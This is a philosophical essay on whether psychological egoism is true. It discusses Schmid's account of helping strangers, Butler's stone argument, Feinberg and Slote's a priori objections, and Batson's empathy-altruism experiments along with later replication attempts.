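Davidson's account of action seems to rule out genuine altruism. *Lending a Hand* (Schmid 2009) presents the difficulty as a conflict between two plausible claims. One is that behaviour counts as my action only if my own pro attitudes and beliefs ultimately explain it. The other is that behaviour is genuinely altruistic to the extent that the beneficiary's desires, rather than the altruist's, ultimately explain it. Together these imply that nobody can perform a genuinely altruistic action. Suppose Pam rescues Jim. If only Jim's wish to get out explained the movements of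 Pam's legs, the rescue would seem to be Jim's action, performed with Pam's body.

Most philosophers who discuss the conflict give up the second claim. Elliott Sober, David Sloan Wilson and Philip Kitcher distinguish the owner of a desire from its object, as Broad did, and hold that an altruist acts on her own desires for other people's good. Schmid accepts that many altruists do this but doubts that all do.

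### The stranger at the door

Schmid thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on heroes and donors. His main example comes from the economist Herbert Gintis, who was standing with his suitcases outside a conference building in Chicago, unable to find the button that opened the door. A passer-by noticed, pressed the button and left without waiting to be thanked. People constantly do such things, like moving along a bench so that somebody can sit down or lifting the other end of a pram. They help with whatever the other person is visibly trying to do, with almost no effort or thought, and without asking whether it is good for that person.

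According to research that Schmid cites, volunteers and donors usually say they wanted to do something useful or to do good deeds for others. Schmid expects the woman at the door to answer differently. Asked why she pressed the button, she would probably say "Because he couldn't find it." Someone who moved along a bench to make room would say that the other person wanted to sit down. Both would mention what the other person wanted or was trying to do, and leave out their own desires.

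One might reply that the woman is justifying her action. She explains why it was good to press the button, and leaves out her own wish to help because it is too obvious to mention. Schmid responds with a variation suggested by a referee. The woman now has a colleague who is nearer to the button, knows how it works and can see that Gintis is stuck, but does nothing, so she presses it herself.

If we ask why *she* pressed it and her colleague did not, we are asking about her motives. A justification would not answer the question, because both had an equally good reason to help. Schmid thinks she could still naturally say, "Because he wanted to get in, and my colleague didn't bother to help." She would again be explaining her action by Gintis's desire.

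The variation is a problem for Schmid. Both women could see that Gintis wanted to get in, so his desire cannot explain why only one of them acted. The remark that her colleague did not bother repeats the difference we asked her to explain. The two women must have differed in some way, and a defender of philosophical egoism will say that one of them wanted to help.

Schmid can agree that, in one sense, she wanted to help. "Wanting" something can mean aiming at it or having a desire that leads one to aim at it. A thirsty man intends to drink, and his thirst is the desire behind that intention. The woman did aim to press the button, since she was not sleepwalking and Gintis was not controlling her arm. But Schmid argues that only the intention had to be hers, and that the desire behind it could be Gintis's desire to get in.

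He therefore separates two ideas that Davidson's broad term "pro attitude" conflates. "Intentional autonomy" means that a person's behaviour is her own action because the intention is hers. "Motivational autarky" means that the motives behind her intentions are always her own as well. Schmid accepts the first as a condition of normal action and rejects the second. He thinks motivational autarky is a cultural ideal of the independent, responsible adult, which philosophers have mistaken for a feature of all action. People who love or trust someone often do as that person wishes without first making the wish their own.

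### Sen on commitment

Schmid counts Amartya Sen as an ally because Sen thinks that people sometimes choose against their own preferences. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Sen distinguishes narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment in *Rational Fools*. A person acts from sympathy when other people's fortunes directly affect her own welfare. If Hobbes gave alms because the beggar's misery made him miserable, he acted from sympathy. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (Understanding Society, 2012) describes acting from commitment as making a choice that leads to an outcome one does not subjectively prefer.

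Peacock notes that Sen regards actions based on sympathy as egoistic. This concedes too much to the egoist, as Lincoln did when he called saving the piglets selfish, but Sen's case for commitment does not depend on that concession.

He holds that adding concern for others to a person's preferences is not enough to account for commitment, as cooperation shows. Suppose two women fish the same lake, and each must decide whether to limit her catch. The numbers show how each woman ranks the outcomes by her own preferences, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, with any concern she has for the other already included.

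| | The other limits her catch | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| I limit mine | 3 for me, 3 for her | 1 for me, 4 for her |
| I do not | 4 for me, 1 for her | 2 for me, 2 for her |

Whatever the other woman does, I prefer the result of not limiting my catch, since 4 is better than 3 and 2 is better than 1. The same is true of her. If we both act on our preferences, we each get 2, whereas we would each get 3 if we both followed a rule of restraint. According to Peacock, Sen stresses that people who cooperate in this way do better by their true preferences than people who act on them directly. In a later essay, from 1985, Sen adds that a committed person need not be pursuing her own goals and may act on someone else's without making them hers.

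An economist could insist that if I limit my catch, I must have preferred to, but that only brings back the definition of preference as whatever a person chooses. A follower of Davidson could give a better answer, agreeing that I acted against my ranking of the outcomes but pointing out that I also accept a rule about fishing, and that accepting a rule is a pro attitude too. Sen's example therefore counts against the claim that people always choose the outcome they prefer, but not against the much weaker claim that some pro attitude of the agent's own lies behind every action.

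### Whether the helper must still want to help

Sen foresaw that critics would call it an illusion to think people can pursue goals other than their own, because pursuing something makes it one's own goal. The same objection to Schmid is that the woman at the door must have wanted Gintis to get in, or she would have walked past.

If the objection means only that she pressed the button on purpose, Schmid has already granted it. It is interesting only if it means that she had a desire in some fuller sense, such as Pigden's. Suppose the button had not worked. If she would then have knocked on the glass to attract a porter, it is natural to say that she wanted Gintis to get in. If she would have shrugged and walked on, her desire was weak, or perhaps she had none. Schmid observes that people usually stop giving this sort of help when it might make them miss a train. That doesn't settle whether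 they act on a desire of their own, since they could have only a slight desire to help or could be giving little weight to the stranger's desire.

Schmid explains the difference between the two women by empathy. He follows the psychologist Theodor Lipps, who held that seeing what someone is trying to do already involves an impulse to join in. When we watch an elderly passenger struggling to lift her suitcase onto a rack, we feel the impulse at once and have to learn to suppress it. Schmid denies that this is just good manners, because we also feel such an impulse when manners require us to hold back, as when a man who stutters gets stuck in a sentence and we feel an impulse to finish it for him.

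The stuttering example is good evidence that the impulse does not come from a rule of politeness, but it does not show that the impulse isn't a desire. Davidson's pro attitudes include urges and the most fleeting fancies, and a sudden impulse to help a man through a door seems to be one of these. If the woman felt it and her colleague did not, an attitude of her own helps explain why she acted. She and Gintis both wanted him to get in, though her desire lasted only a few seconds.

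Schmid also argues from a parallel with our own desires. When I am thirsty, I do not need a further desire to satisfy my thirst before I can decide to drink. If I did, I would presumably need another desire to satisfy that one, and so on without end. He sees no reason why I should need a further desire when the thirst I am aware of is yours. But my own thirst is already a pull towards drinking, and it can move me before I notice it, as when I reach for a glass while reading. Your thirst can move me only if I notice it and respond to it in some way, since people can notice that somebody is thirsty and not care. It is hard to describe that response without mentioning something very like a desire.

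So Schmid has probably not shown that anyone acts without a pro attitude of her own in Davidson's broad sense, but this does not help the egoist. If the woman at the door acted directly on Gintis's desire, the premise that everyone acts on her own desires is false. If she acted on a desire of her own, she wanted a stranger to get through the door, and she left before he could thank her.

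## Whether egoism can be refuted a priori

Critics of egoism also make conceptual arguments. Some want to show only that egoism could have been false, while others hope to show that it is false without studying anyone's motives.

Showing that psychological egoism could have been false is much easier than showing that it is false. We can describe an astronaut walking on Mars without contradicting ourselves, so the claim that nobody has ever walked there isn't a conceptual truth, but the description doesn't show that anyone has. In the same way, one coherent description of a person with an ultimate desire for something other than her own good would show that egoism isn't a conceptual truth, but not that any actual person has such a desire.

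### The tea party and the brother's ruin

Williams's madman wants chimpanzees to have a tea party in the cathedral, a desire that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare, including his own. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism gives a more ordinary example, a walker who kicks a stone just for the hell of it. If we can describe either of them without contradiction, egoism is not a conceptual truth, even if no such person has ever lived.

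An egoist can add to the story that the madman enjoys imagining the party or wants people to remember him for it. But we can also tell the story without these additions, and she has to find a contradiction in that version. Some descriptions that sound possible do contain a hidden contradiction. Suppose a village barber shaves all the men who don't shave themselves, and no others. If he shaves himself, then he doesn't, and if he doesn't, then he does. So if a description seems coherent, that is good evidence that it is, but not proof. The egoist's a priori arguments were attempts to find a similar contradiction in the madman's story, and they failed.

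The madman does not refute an egoist who thinks that psychological laws prevent people from having such desires. She can admit that he is conceivable, just as a physicist can admit that a stone falling upwards is. To refute her, we would need a real person like him. But the Stanford entry notes that hedonists typically answer apparent counterexamples with a rival account of the person's motives. We cannot tell from concepts alone which account is true of a particular walker.

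The madman also doesn't show that altruism is possible, since he isn't trying to help anyone. A cautious egoist could give up her thesis about tea parties and still hold that nobody could conceivably want another person's good for its own sake. Malice makes this position harder to defend. Suppose a man has papers that will ruin his brother, and he arranges for a solicitor to publish them after his own death. He won't be there to enjoy the result. Feinberg thinks a malevolent person often treats another's injury as an end in itself and may pursue it with no thought for his own interests.

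If this man's desire is conceivable, people can conceivably have ultimate desires about how someone else's life goes. It would then be odd if they could want it to go badly but not well. Moran, citing Hume on vengeance, calls this restriction arbitrary. Hume lists hunger, thirst, fame, power and vengeance as things that move people directly. He then asks, in a passage quoted in *Butler's Stone and Ultimate Psychological Hedonism* (Nilsson 2013), "where is the difficulty in conceiving" that benevolence might do the same. An arbitrary restriction could still hold as a fact about human beings. But someone who says that altruism is inconceivable has to show that the concept of desire itself rules out wanting a brother's recovery but not wanting his ruin.

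Feinberg goes further and suggests that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others as often as to help them. If he is right, and if they were not seeking relief or a moment of triumph, egoism is false of many people. But his claim is historical, and he could not have reached it by analysing the concept of malice.

### Butler's stone

Butler tried to show that people want things other than their own pleasure. In Sermon XI he argues that nobody would enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone unless they had an appetite for one rather than the other. Elliott Sober named this argument "Butler's stone". It has had many admirers, including Broad, who thought Butler had killed psychological egoism so thoroughly that modern readers may feel Butler is "flogging dead horses".

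Butler seems to say that all pleasure in external things depends on a prior desire. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, points out that this is too strong, since a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who didn't already want it. In his version of the argument, Butler therefore claims only that *some* pleasures arise because a person gets something she already wanted, and could not have arisen otherwise. In May's example, a runner who comes second will be happy if she wanted a place in the top three, but disappointed if she cared only about winning. The result is the same in both cases, so her desire seems to explain the difference in how she feels.

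With this change, the argument runs:

(1) Some pleasures arise only because a person gets something, other than pleasure, that she already wanted.

(2) So people sometimes want things other than pleasure.

(3) So some of their ultimate desires are for things other than pleasure.

Feinberg's objection to Lincoln is an argument of this kind. Feinberg argues that saving the piglets could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about them, and concludes that Lincoln was concerned for their welfare for its own sake.

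Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson object that (3) does not follow from (2). As May reports their reply, Butler has at most established this sequence, in which each arrow means "caused":

desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist can accept all of this and add an earlier step:

ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

In the longer sequence, the person still desires food before she gets any pleasure from eating, as Butler says, but she wants the food only as a means to that pleasure. The pleasure can be the reason for a desire it depends on because, as Tilley explains, the *expectation* of pleasure can come before the desire, even though the pleasure itself comes after.

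Lord Kames, a Scottish judge and philosopher, offered a version of the argument in 1751 that would rule this out. He argued that nobody can look forward to gratification from a kind deed until she wants to do it, because the deed will not gratify her unless she wants to do it. Tilley answers that we can expect pleasure from something we don't yet want, perhaps because someone we trust recommends it or because it resembles things we have enjoyed. Suppose a friend who knows my tastes tells me I would love birdwatching. I don't yet care whether I ever see a bittern, but I believe that if I took up the hobby I would soon want to see one and would be thrilled when I did. I may buy binoculars for the sake of that thrill.

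The same reply applies to Lincoln's case. People kept awake by a car alarm want it to stop, and feel relieved when it does, without caring about the car. Perhaps the sow's cries affected Lincoln in this way. He said that he would have had no peace of mind *all day*, even though the coach would soon have carried him out of earshot, but a hedonist can suppose that the memory would have nagged at him like a tune stuck in his head. This may be harder to believe than that he was sorry for the pigs, but it is possible, and Feinberg's argument would have to rule it out to refute hedonism just by reasoning about pleasure and desire.

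### Strengthening the premise

Butler's defenders could close the gap by changing (1) to say that some pleasures arise only because a person gets something other than pleasure that she wanted *for its own sake*. Then (3) follows immediately. But anyone who believed that people want only pleasure for its own sake would reject the new premise. May concludes that the revised argument plausibly begs the question. Its defender would need some independent reason to think that the runner's desire for a medal, or Lincoln's for the pigs' safety, was ultimate.

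Even with this premise, the argument may refute only hedonism. Shaver applies Butler's argument to welfare in general. On this version, I would get no welfare from playing hockey unless I wanted to play for its own sake. An egoist who isn't a hedonist can agree, and say that wanting to play is a self-regarding desire and that fulfilling it is part of my welfare. If I get welfare from helping others, she can say that I wanted to be the one who helped, because this satisfied my desire for power. Butler's defender would have to show that I wanted the others to do well for their own sake, and my enjoyment of helping doesn't show that.

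Slote (2020), in *Between Psychology and Philosophy*, tries to supply the missing support for Butler. He notes that astronauts have complained about food squeezed from tubes, which may taste of beef or chicken but gives them nothing to chew. Eating ice cream produces a pleasant taste that we can describe without mentioning eating, but Slote thinks that chewing produces no such separate pleasure, and that people simply take pleasure in chewing food. He infers that they want to chew food, not merely to have a pleasant feeling that chewing causes.

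Slote is right that we often cannot describe a pleasure without mentioning the activity that someone enjoys. But it doesn't follow that the person wants the activity apart from the enjoyment. A hedonist can say that the astronauts miss the pleasant *experience* of chewing. We could test this by asking whether an astronaut with a completely numb mouth would still want to chew. I suspect that most would not, but either answer would be an empirical finding about astronauts and would not tell us about the concept of desire.

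Some philosophers think Butler was attacking a different theory. Nilsson distinguishes ultimate hedonism, on which every *ultimate* desire is for pleasure, from reductive hedonism, on which *every* desire is really a desire for pleasure. A reductive hedonist would say that someone who claims to want a new watch actually wants only the pleasure she connects with owning it. Nilsson agrees that Butler's argument fails against ultimate hedonism but thinks it refutes the reductive kind. Tilley doubts that it refutes even the reductive kind, because a reductive hedonist will take "a desire for food" in Butler's premise to mean a desire for the pleasure of eating, and on that reading (2) does not follow. He grants that the argument may persuade undecided people, since most of them will take the words literally.

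Nilsson also uses Butler's point to build a new argument against ultimate hedonism. Employees who want their boss to be happy, or students who want the same for their teachers, may expect what he calls an external benefit, such as better treatment from a boss in a good mood. Once they have the desire, they can also expect an internal benefit, the pleasure of seeing it fulfilled. Nilsson grants that a hedonist can explain such desires, but he thinks it is harder for her to explain why someone would come to want another person's happiness without expecting any external benefit. This resembles Hutcheson's point that we don't form desires for the sake of the joy of fulfilling them. My plan to take up birdwatching suggests that people sometimes do something like this, though it seems an unlikely account of how parents come to love their children. Nilsson claims to show only that ultimate hedonism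 is implausible.

Although the stone does not refute hedonism, Tilley thinks it undermines a common reason for believing it. Many people notice that we are normally pleased when we get what we want. They conclude that we probably want only what we expect to please us, since this would explain why getting it so often does. William James's example of the liner burning coal shows that a regular accompaniment need not be a purpose, but they can accept this and still hold that hedonism is the *best explanation* of the regularity. If Butler's premise is true, a better explanation is that we are often pleased simply because we wanted the thing and got it, whatever our reason for wanting it. This would account for the runner's joy at coming second whether she wanted a medal for its own sake or to impress her father.

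### A desire only for satisfaction

Feinberg has another argument that does not depend on how people acquire their desires. He says that a hedonist might use "pleasure" to mean either a pleasant sensation, like that of a hot bath, or the satisfaction that often comes from getting what one wants.

If the hedonist means pleasant sensations by "pleasure", Feinberg thinks she is plainly wrong. He cites the Christian martyrs who faced the lions, and Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves alight and threw themselves on German tanks. But these examples are historical, and Feinberg accepts that hedonism is a genuine empirical hypothesis on this interpretation.

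Feinberg's a priori argument begins with a hedonist who says that all anybody wants is satisfaction. If we ask what is to be satisfied, she answers that it is people's desires. If we ask what those desires are for, she has to answer satisfaction, since on her theory people want nothing else. We can then ask again what is to be satisfied, and so on forever. Feinberg concludes that the hedonist has not managed to say what anyone wants. She is like someone who writes a letter asking only that the reader grant the request made in the letter, which gives even a willing reader nothing to do.

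The argument works against anyone who says that *every* desire is for the fulfilment of desire. If Pam wanted only that her desires come true, nothing could count as their coming true. But hedonists need not say this, and most don't. They say that every *ultimate* desire is for pleasure, and allow any number of instrumental desires. If we ask such a hedonist which desires Pam hopes to satisfy, the hedonist can answer that Pam wants Jim to be out of the building. If we ask what that desire is for, the hedonist can say that its object is Jim's safety and that Pam has it because she expects to feel satisfied when he is safe, which leaves no further question to answer.

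She can also say what feeling Pam is after without mentioning fulfilment. Feinberg himself says that by satisfaction he means a feeling of gratification, and a person can want a feeling for what it is like, just as someone can want the warmth of a bath. Desire fulfilment may usually cause the feeling, but it doesn't have to be part of what the person wants.

Feinberg's two senses of "pleasure" also omit a third. In *The Hedonic Good*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, the philosopher G. H. von Wright distinguishes the pleasantness of sensations and the pleasure of getting what one wants from active pleasure, which a person gets from doing things she enjoys, such as playing hockey. Active pleasure isn't a bodily sensation, and she can feel it before she has achieved anything. So a hedonist could reject both of Feinberg's interpretations and say that people ultimately want experiences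 they enjoy, of whatever kind. Von Wright warns that using one word for such different things can create a false impression of unity. Hedonism may therefore be less simple than it looks, but this doesn't make it incoherent.

Moran defends a similar argument, which he finds in Butler. If a person's happiness consists in getting what she wants, she cannot want *only* her own happiness, because then there would be nothing for her to get. Moran therefore thinks it is incoherent to claim that everyone aims only at their own happiness, unless this is just the empty claim that people aim at whatever they aim at.

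This is a serious problem for egoists who believe that a person's good is the fulfilment of her desires. To avoid it, they have to say which particular things people want. But those things could all be states of the person herself, such as being warm, well fed and free from pain. A woman who wanted only these things for their own sake would have definite desires, and all of them would be for her own good. Butler seems to have noticed part of this. In the passage from his Preface that Moran quotes, he says that without particular desires self-love would have nothing to pursue, "excepting only that of avoiding pain". A hedonist can ask why Butler makes an exception for avoiding pain but not for getting pleasure.

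### The paradox of hedonism

People have long observed that those who care only about their own happiness tend not to find it. Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, describes this paradox as the idea that desiring nothing but pleasure for its own sake can be self-defeating. This is no objection to the view that people desire only pleasure. Trying to fall asleep may keep an insomniac awake, but that doesn't show that she isn't trying. As May points out, everyone could still be an egoist even if egoists are bound to be unhappy.

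Feinberg imagines a man called Jones whose only passion is his own happiness. Jones has no curiosity, finds the mountains dull and music mere noise, and takes no interest in sport, politics, religion or other people. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to be miserable. Since some people are happy, Feinberg concludes that they must have strong desires for things other than their own happiness.

Jones probably would be miserable, but Feinberg describes him as enjoying nothing, as well as being an egoist. A different egoist might ski, read novels and give dinners, all for the pleasure she gets from them. If she stopped enjoying skiing, she would give it up. Her only ultimate desire is the same as Jones's, but she has plenty of ways to fulfil it. Feinberg would say that she cannot really enjoy these things unless she values them for themselves, and for some pleasures he may be right. But we would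 have to find out whether he is by comparing people who value skiing in different ways.

Other versions of the paradox concern attention. *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* (2021) quotes Mill's warning, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." This could be true of someone who ultimately desired only happiness, and she could still be happy if she seldom thought about it. Similarly, a golfer who wants to hit the ball well may do better if she doesn't think about her swing. Dietz also discusses the explanation that people are systematically bad at predicting what will make them happy. If so, they may only need to predict better, without changing their ultimate desires.

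### Slote on the impossible egoist

Slote goes further than Butler and argues that a complete egoist could not exist, mainly because many ordinary motives, which he calls neutral, are neither egoistic nor altruistic. He agrees that someone is being egoistic if she wants her colleagues to like her because she needs their support for a promotion. But someone may simply want people to like her. This isn't altruistic, because she isn't trying to do anything for them, and Slote thinks it isn't egoistic either, because their opinion matters to her in itself.

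He proposes that a motive is egoistic if and only if it places no intrinsic importance on anything outside the person who has it. By this standard, neither curiosity about the moon nor a child's desire for her mother's love is egoistic. He adds that a true egoist would not care what happened to a person he hated, except as it affected his own plans. Someone who wants revenge does care, and so unintentionally treats his enemy as important.

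Slote then argues that nobody could live without some neutral motives. When we hear a small noise to our left, we turn to see what made it, usually with no further purpose. He regards this as a basic form of curiosity, and thinks that without it we would learn too little about the world to survive. Young children also want mastery for its own sake, as when a child insists on feeding himself although his mother is willing to feed him.

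Whether Slote refutes egoism depends largely on how he defines "egoistic." If a child wants her mother to love her, her mother matters to her, but so does being loved, which many people think is good for a person in itself. An egoist who agrees can say that the child ultimately wants something for her own good, even though it involves someone else. Slote would still call the desire neutral. He even denies that the desire for food is purely egoistic, because people want to chew something. Egoists can make their theory true by defining self-interest as whatever a person prefers, and Slote risks making it false in much the same way by defining "egoistic" so narrowly that it hardly covers the desire for food.

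Curiosity is a better example, because it is hard to see how knowing what made a noise is good for me if I have no use for the knowledge. An egoist might answer that we turn towards noises automatically, without any desire, or that we enjoy finding things out. Slote admits that the turning is fairly automatic but says it is still something we want and choose to do. He may well be right about human beings, but he relies on what psychologists have learned about children and on what he thinks could have evolved. So even if complete egoists are impossible, we don't know that a priori.

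To refute egoism from concepts alone, a critic would have to show that a world of egoists is inconceivable. Yet we seem able to conceive of a world where people want nothing for its own sake except pleasant experiences and freedom from pain. They enjoy novelty, so they explore. They enjoy company and the sight of a contented child, so they make friends and look after their children. They may never think about why they do these things. One of them in Pam's place might still run up the stairs, because she would find Jim's shouting unbearable.

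## What experiments and observation can decide

If egoism could be true or false, we have to study people to find out which it is. In *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964), Slote accepted that the a priori arguments fail but defended egoism on the ground that it "may well have a basis in the empirical facts". Much later, he argued that a complete egoist could not exist.

### Slote on learned motives

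Slote drew on the behaviourist psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner. In their theories, people are born with a few drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, which Slote describes as basically selfish, and learn all their other motives through reward. A baby comes to want his mother's company because it regularly brings food and warmth. Later he wants her approval, and later still he wants to be kind, because she approves of kindness.

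Such a history would not by itself make his kindness selfish, so Slote relies on the behaviourists' further claim that learned motives remain functionally dependent on the basic drives. A learned motive is functionally dependent if it dies out once acting on it no longer leads, even indirectly, to the basic rewards. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued that some learned motives are "functionally autonomous", such as a retired sailor's craving for the sea.

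Functional dependence alone would not rule out sacrifice. Suppose Pam's concern for her colleagues would fade within a year if it never brought her anything. While it lasted, it could still lead her to give up far more than she got back. So Slote needs a second hypothesis, that people who act on a learned motive do not sacrifice more of the basic rewards than they gain.

Slote thought both hypotheses could turn out to be false. Psychologists were still arguing about functional autonomy, and they might find motives that outlast their rewards or people who knowingly give up more than they get. Even if both hypotheses were true, egoism might not follow. As with LaFollette's thesis, what keeps a motive going need not be what it aims at.

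May (2011), in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging*, calls the psychology behind Slote's paper dated. Psychologists have largely given up trying to derive every motive from a few bodily drives. Contrary evidence already existed when Slote wrote. In 1958 Harry Harlow reported that infant monkeys spent most of their time clinging to a soft cloth figure, even when a wire figure supplied their milk.

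Research on children has also made functional dependence look less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical approaches to altruism, revised in 2025, describes experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which eighteen-month-old toddlers crossed a room to pick up a clothespin an adult had dropped. They helped without a prompt or a reward, even when they had to leave a new toy. Rewarding slightly older children seemed to make them less inclined to help. These findings do not refute egoism, because the toddlers may have wanted approval or learned to help from earlier rewards. But we would not expect these results if helping died out without rewards.

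Learning by reward is well established, even in sea slugs. But Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that it can give a person an ultimate desire for someone else's good. They see a "taint" of egoism in how the person acquired that desire, though they still count it as a kind of altruism.

### Batson's experiment with Elaine

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson has spent about four decades trying to find out what people who help others ultimately want. He uses "empathy" for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need, and distinguishes it from personal distress, which includes alarm and anxiety. Psychologists broadly agree that people who feel more empathy help more. According to Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, they help more because empathy produces an ultimate desire to relieve the other person's suffering.

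Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain how behaviour can reveal an ultimate desire. In their example, Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, who is rich. He wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime Suzie's father sends her two tickets to the concert, and she walks past Frank and invites John. Frank can now be fairly sure that she wanted to go to the concert, because she lost interest in him once she could go without him. Offering Lincoln a drug to make him forget the pig would have been a test of the same kind.

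In 1981 Batson, Bruce Duncan and colleagues asked women students to watch another student, Elaine, on what they believed was closed-circuit television. Elaine was working with the experimenters, who had prerecorded the scene. As she performed a task, she appeared to receive electric shocks and to find them very uncomfortable. After the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. An assistant then suggested that the student watching might take her place.

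The experimenters varied how much empathy the students were likely to feel by showing each of them a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half the students, her values and interests closely matched their own, and for the others they were very different. People tend to feel more empathy for those they think resemble them. The experimenters also varied how easily the students could escape. They told some that they could go if they didn't want to change places, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. With eleven students in each group, these percentages agreed to take the shocks:

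| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

If empathy is just an unpleasant feeling that people want to end, the students in the second row should have helped less when they could simply leave, but only those in the first row did. The groups were small, but the difference between two students out of eleven and ten out of eleven is large, and Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments.

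The one exception came when the experimenters told people that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Then even those who felt a good deal of empathy mostly helped only if they could not easily leave. But a person can want to spare Elaine for her own sake and want even more to avoid severe pain, so this result doesn't show that empathetic people in the milder experiments wanted only their own relief.

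A more serious objection is that leaving the room may not bring relief. Perhaps students who felt empathy expected the thought of Elaine to keep troubling them, as the pig had troubled Lincoln. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily people thought they could escape psychologically as well as physically. Empathy was still associated with more helping when people thought psychological escape was fairly easy. This test comes close to offering Lincoln the drug, and its result counts against the egoist.

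### Blame, praise and a better mood

Besides relief, an egoist can suggest that people who feel sorry for someone may help because they expect others to think especially badly of them if they do nothing. In 1986, Jim Fultz and colleagues tested this by giving students notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and later inviting them to spend time with her. They told some that nobody would know if they declined. Students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had read the notes objectively, even when they could refuse in secret.

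A guilty conscience is harder to escape. In one of several studies that Batson and Shaw describe, people could take electric shocks in another person's place only if they first passed a test. Someone who wanted only a clear conscience could volunteer and then not try very hard, especially if the experimenters had said that most people failed. When people believed the test was difficult, those who felt little empathy did do worse, while those who felt a lot of empathy did better.

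Alternatively, people might help because they want the praise or pride that comes from it. Batson and colleagues led participants to expect that they could save someone from shocks without giving anything up. They then told some participants that, by chance, they would not be helping, and told some of these that the victim was no longer facing shocks. People who felt empathy were as pleased when the victim escaped by chance as when they helped. If they had wanted the praise or pride, they should have been disappointed that they hadn't helped.

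Robert Cialdini suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. But people who felt empathy were no less likely to help when they expected something else to improve their mood. K. D. Smith and colleagues proposed instead that people want to share the other person's joy. If so, empathy should increase helping only when people expect to hear how things turned out. Batson thinks later experiments have ruled this out too, but Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson disagree.

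### Desires that involve both self and other

Sober and Wilson also doubt that the experiments on mood refute Cialdini's suggestion. They point out that sadness is usually about something in particular, and not just any pleasant experience will relieve it. Someone who is sad about Elaine may want only to feel better, but think that nothing except helping Elaine will achieve this.

May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, replies by asking which desires that involve both oneself and another person are egoistic. Milhouse ultimately wants to steal an enjoyable kiss from Lisa, and doesn't care how she feels about it. Nate ultimately wants to be the one who saves Brenda from under a car. Liz ultimately wants a game of tennis that both she and Tracy will enjoy. Sober and Wilson classify such desires as neither egoistic nor altruistic. May thinks we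 should classify them by whose benefit is part of what the person wants. Milhouse's desire includes a benefit only to himself, so it is egoistic. Nate's includes a benefit to Brenda, so it is altruistic. Liz's is at least not egoistic, because she wants Tracy to enjoy the game, and not merely as a means.

This is a problem for Sober and Wilson. If people who feel sad about Elaine ultimately want to feel better *through Elaine's being helped*, then Elaine's benefit is part of what they ultimately want, and their desire is not egoistic by May's test. The egoist can avoid this by saying that they ultimately want just to feel better and merely believe that helping Elaine is the only way to do so. This version of egoism is consistent, but May thinks it fails too, because the study of psychological escape suggests that such beliefs were not why people helped.

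Not everyone accepts May's test. Stephen Stich and colleagues find it hard to classify a person's desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, and conclude that the line between egoism and altruism is somewhat vague. If Pam would have been sorry to see a firefighter reach Jim first, there may be no precise answer to how egoistic her desire was.

In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues argued that when we feel close to people or take their perspective, we partly stop distinguishing them from ourselves. To measure this "oneness", they asked people to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and to say how readily they would use the word "we". But someone can choose heavily overlapping circles to describe her marriage without thinking that she is her husband. To be egoistic in helping him, she would have to think that she was literally helping herself, as a woman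 does when she saves for her own old age. May points out that a person who believed she existed in two bodies would probably be deluded.

### How strong the evidence is now

Batson argues for altruism by ruling out egoistic explanations, so his case depends on whether he has considered all the plausible ones. The Stanford entry suggests one that he has not tested. People who believe in an all-knowing God cannot expect to keep a refusal to help Janet secret, and they may think that God is more likely to punish them for ignoring someone they feel sorry for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls this omission surprising, since Batson has studied religious people's motives for helping. Researchers could begin by checking whether empathy has the same effect on atheists.

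An egoist might also object that testing one motive at a time proves little, because people acted to get relief in one experiment and to avoid guilt in another. Batson answers in the chapter *A Gang* that when he tested each new motive, he made sure the ones he had already dismissed could not explain the results.

Some alternative explanations of helping threaten altruism without supporting egoism. A person may help because she ultimately wants to uphold justice or follow a social norm, and according to the Stanford entry, defenders of altruism have hardly begun to rule this out. People may also sometimes help out of habit, with no ultimate desire. The Stanford entry counts this against egoism too, but egoism is a thesis about what people ultimately desire, so behaviour that involves no ultimate desire is not an exception to it.

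A more basic worry is that the findings may not be reliable. Fultz's two studies had only 22 and 32 participants. According to Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026), McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated his work in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* and did not get the same result. Yamamoto and Hashimoto also cite a 2020 meta-analysis which found that asking people to imagine another's feelings does not reliably produce more empathy than giving them no such instruction.

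Yamamoto and Hashimoto had 100 Japanese students divide 500 yen between themselves and a stranger, and told some of them that the stranger had just lost 400 yen in a lottery. When the stranger would learn how much the students gave and which room they were in, students gave an average of 318 yen to the unlucky strangers and 192 yen to the others. When the stranger would not know about the decision, they gave an average of 210 yen to the unlucky strangers and 229 yen to the others. The students seem to have been generous for the sake of reputation, but those who heard about the loss reported no more empathy than those who did not. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what people want when they feel empathy.

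Larger studies have had mixed results. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between empathy and helping in an online study of 680 people. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports three experiments with 1,188 people, in which attempts to change how much empathy people felt had no effect on how well they learned to benefit someone in need. But how quickly someone learns a task may not show how much she wants to help.

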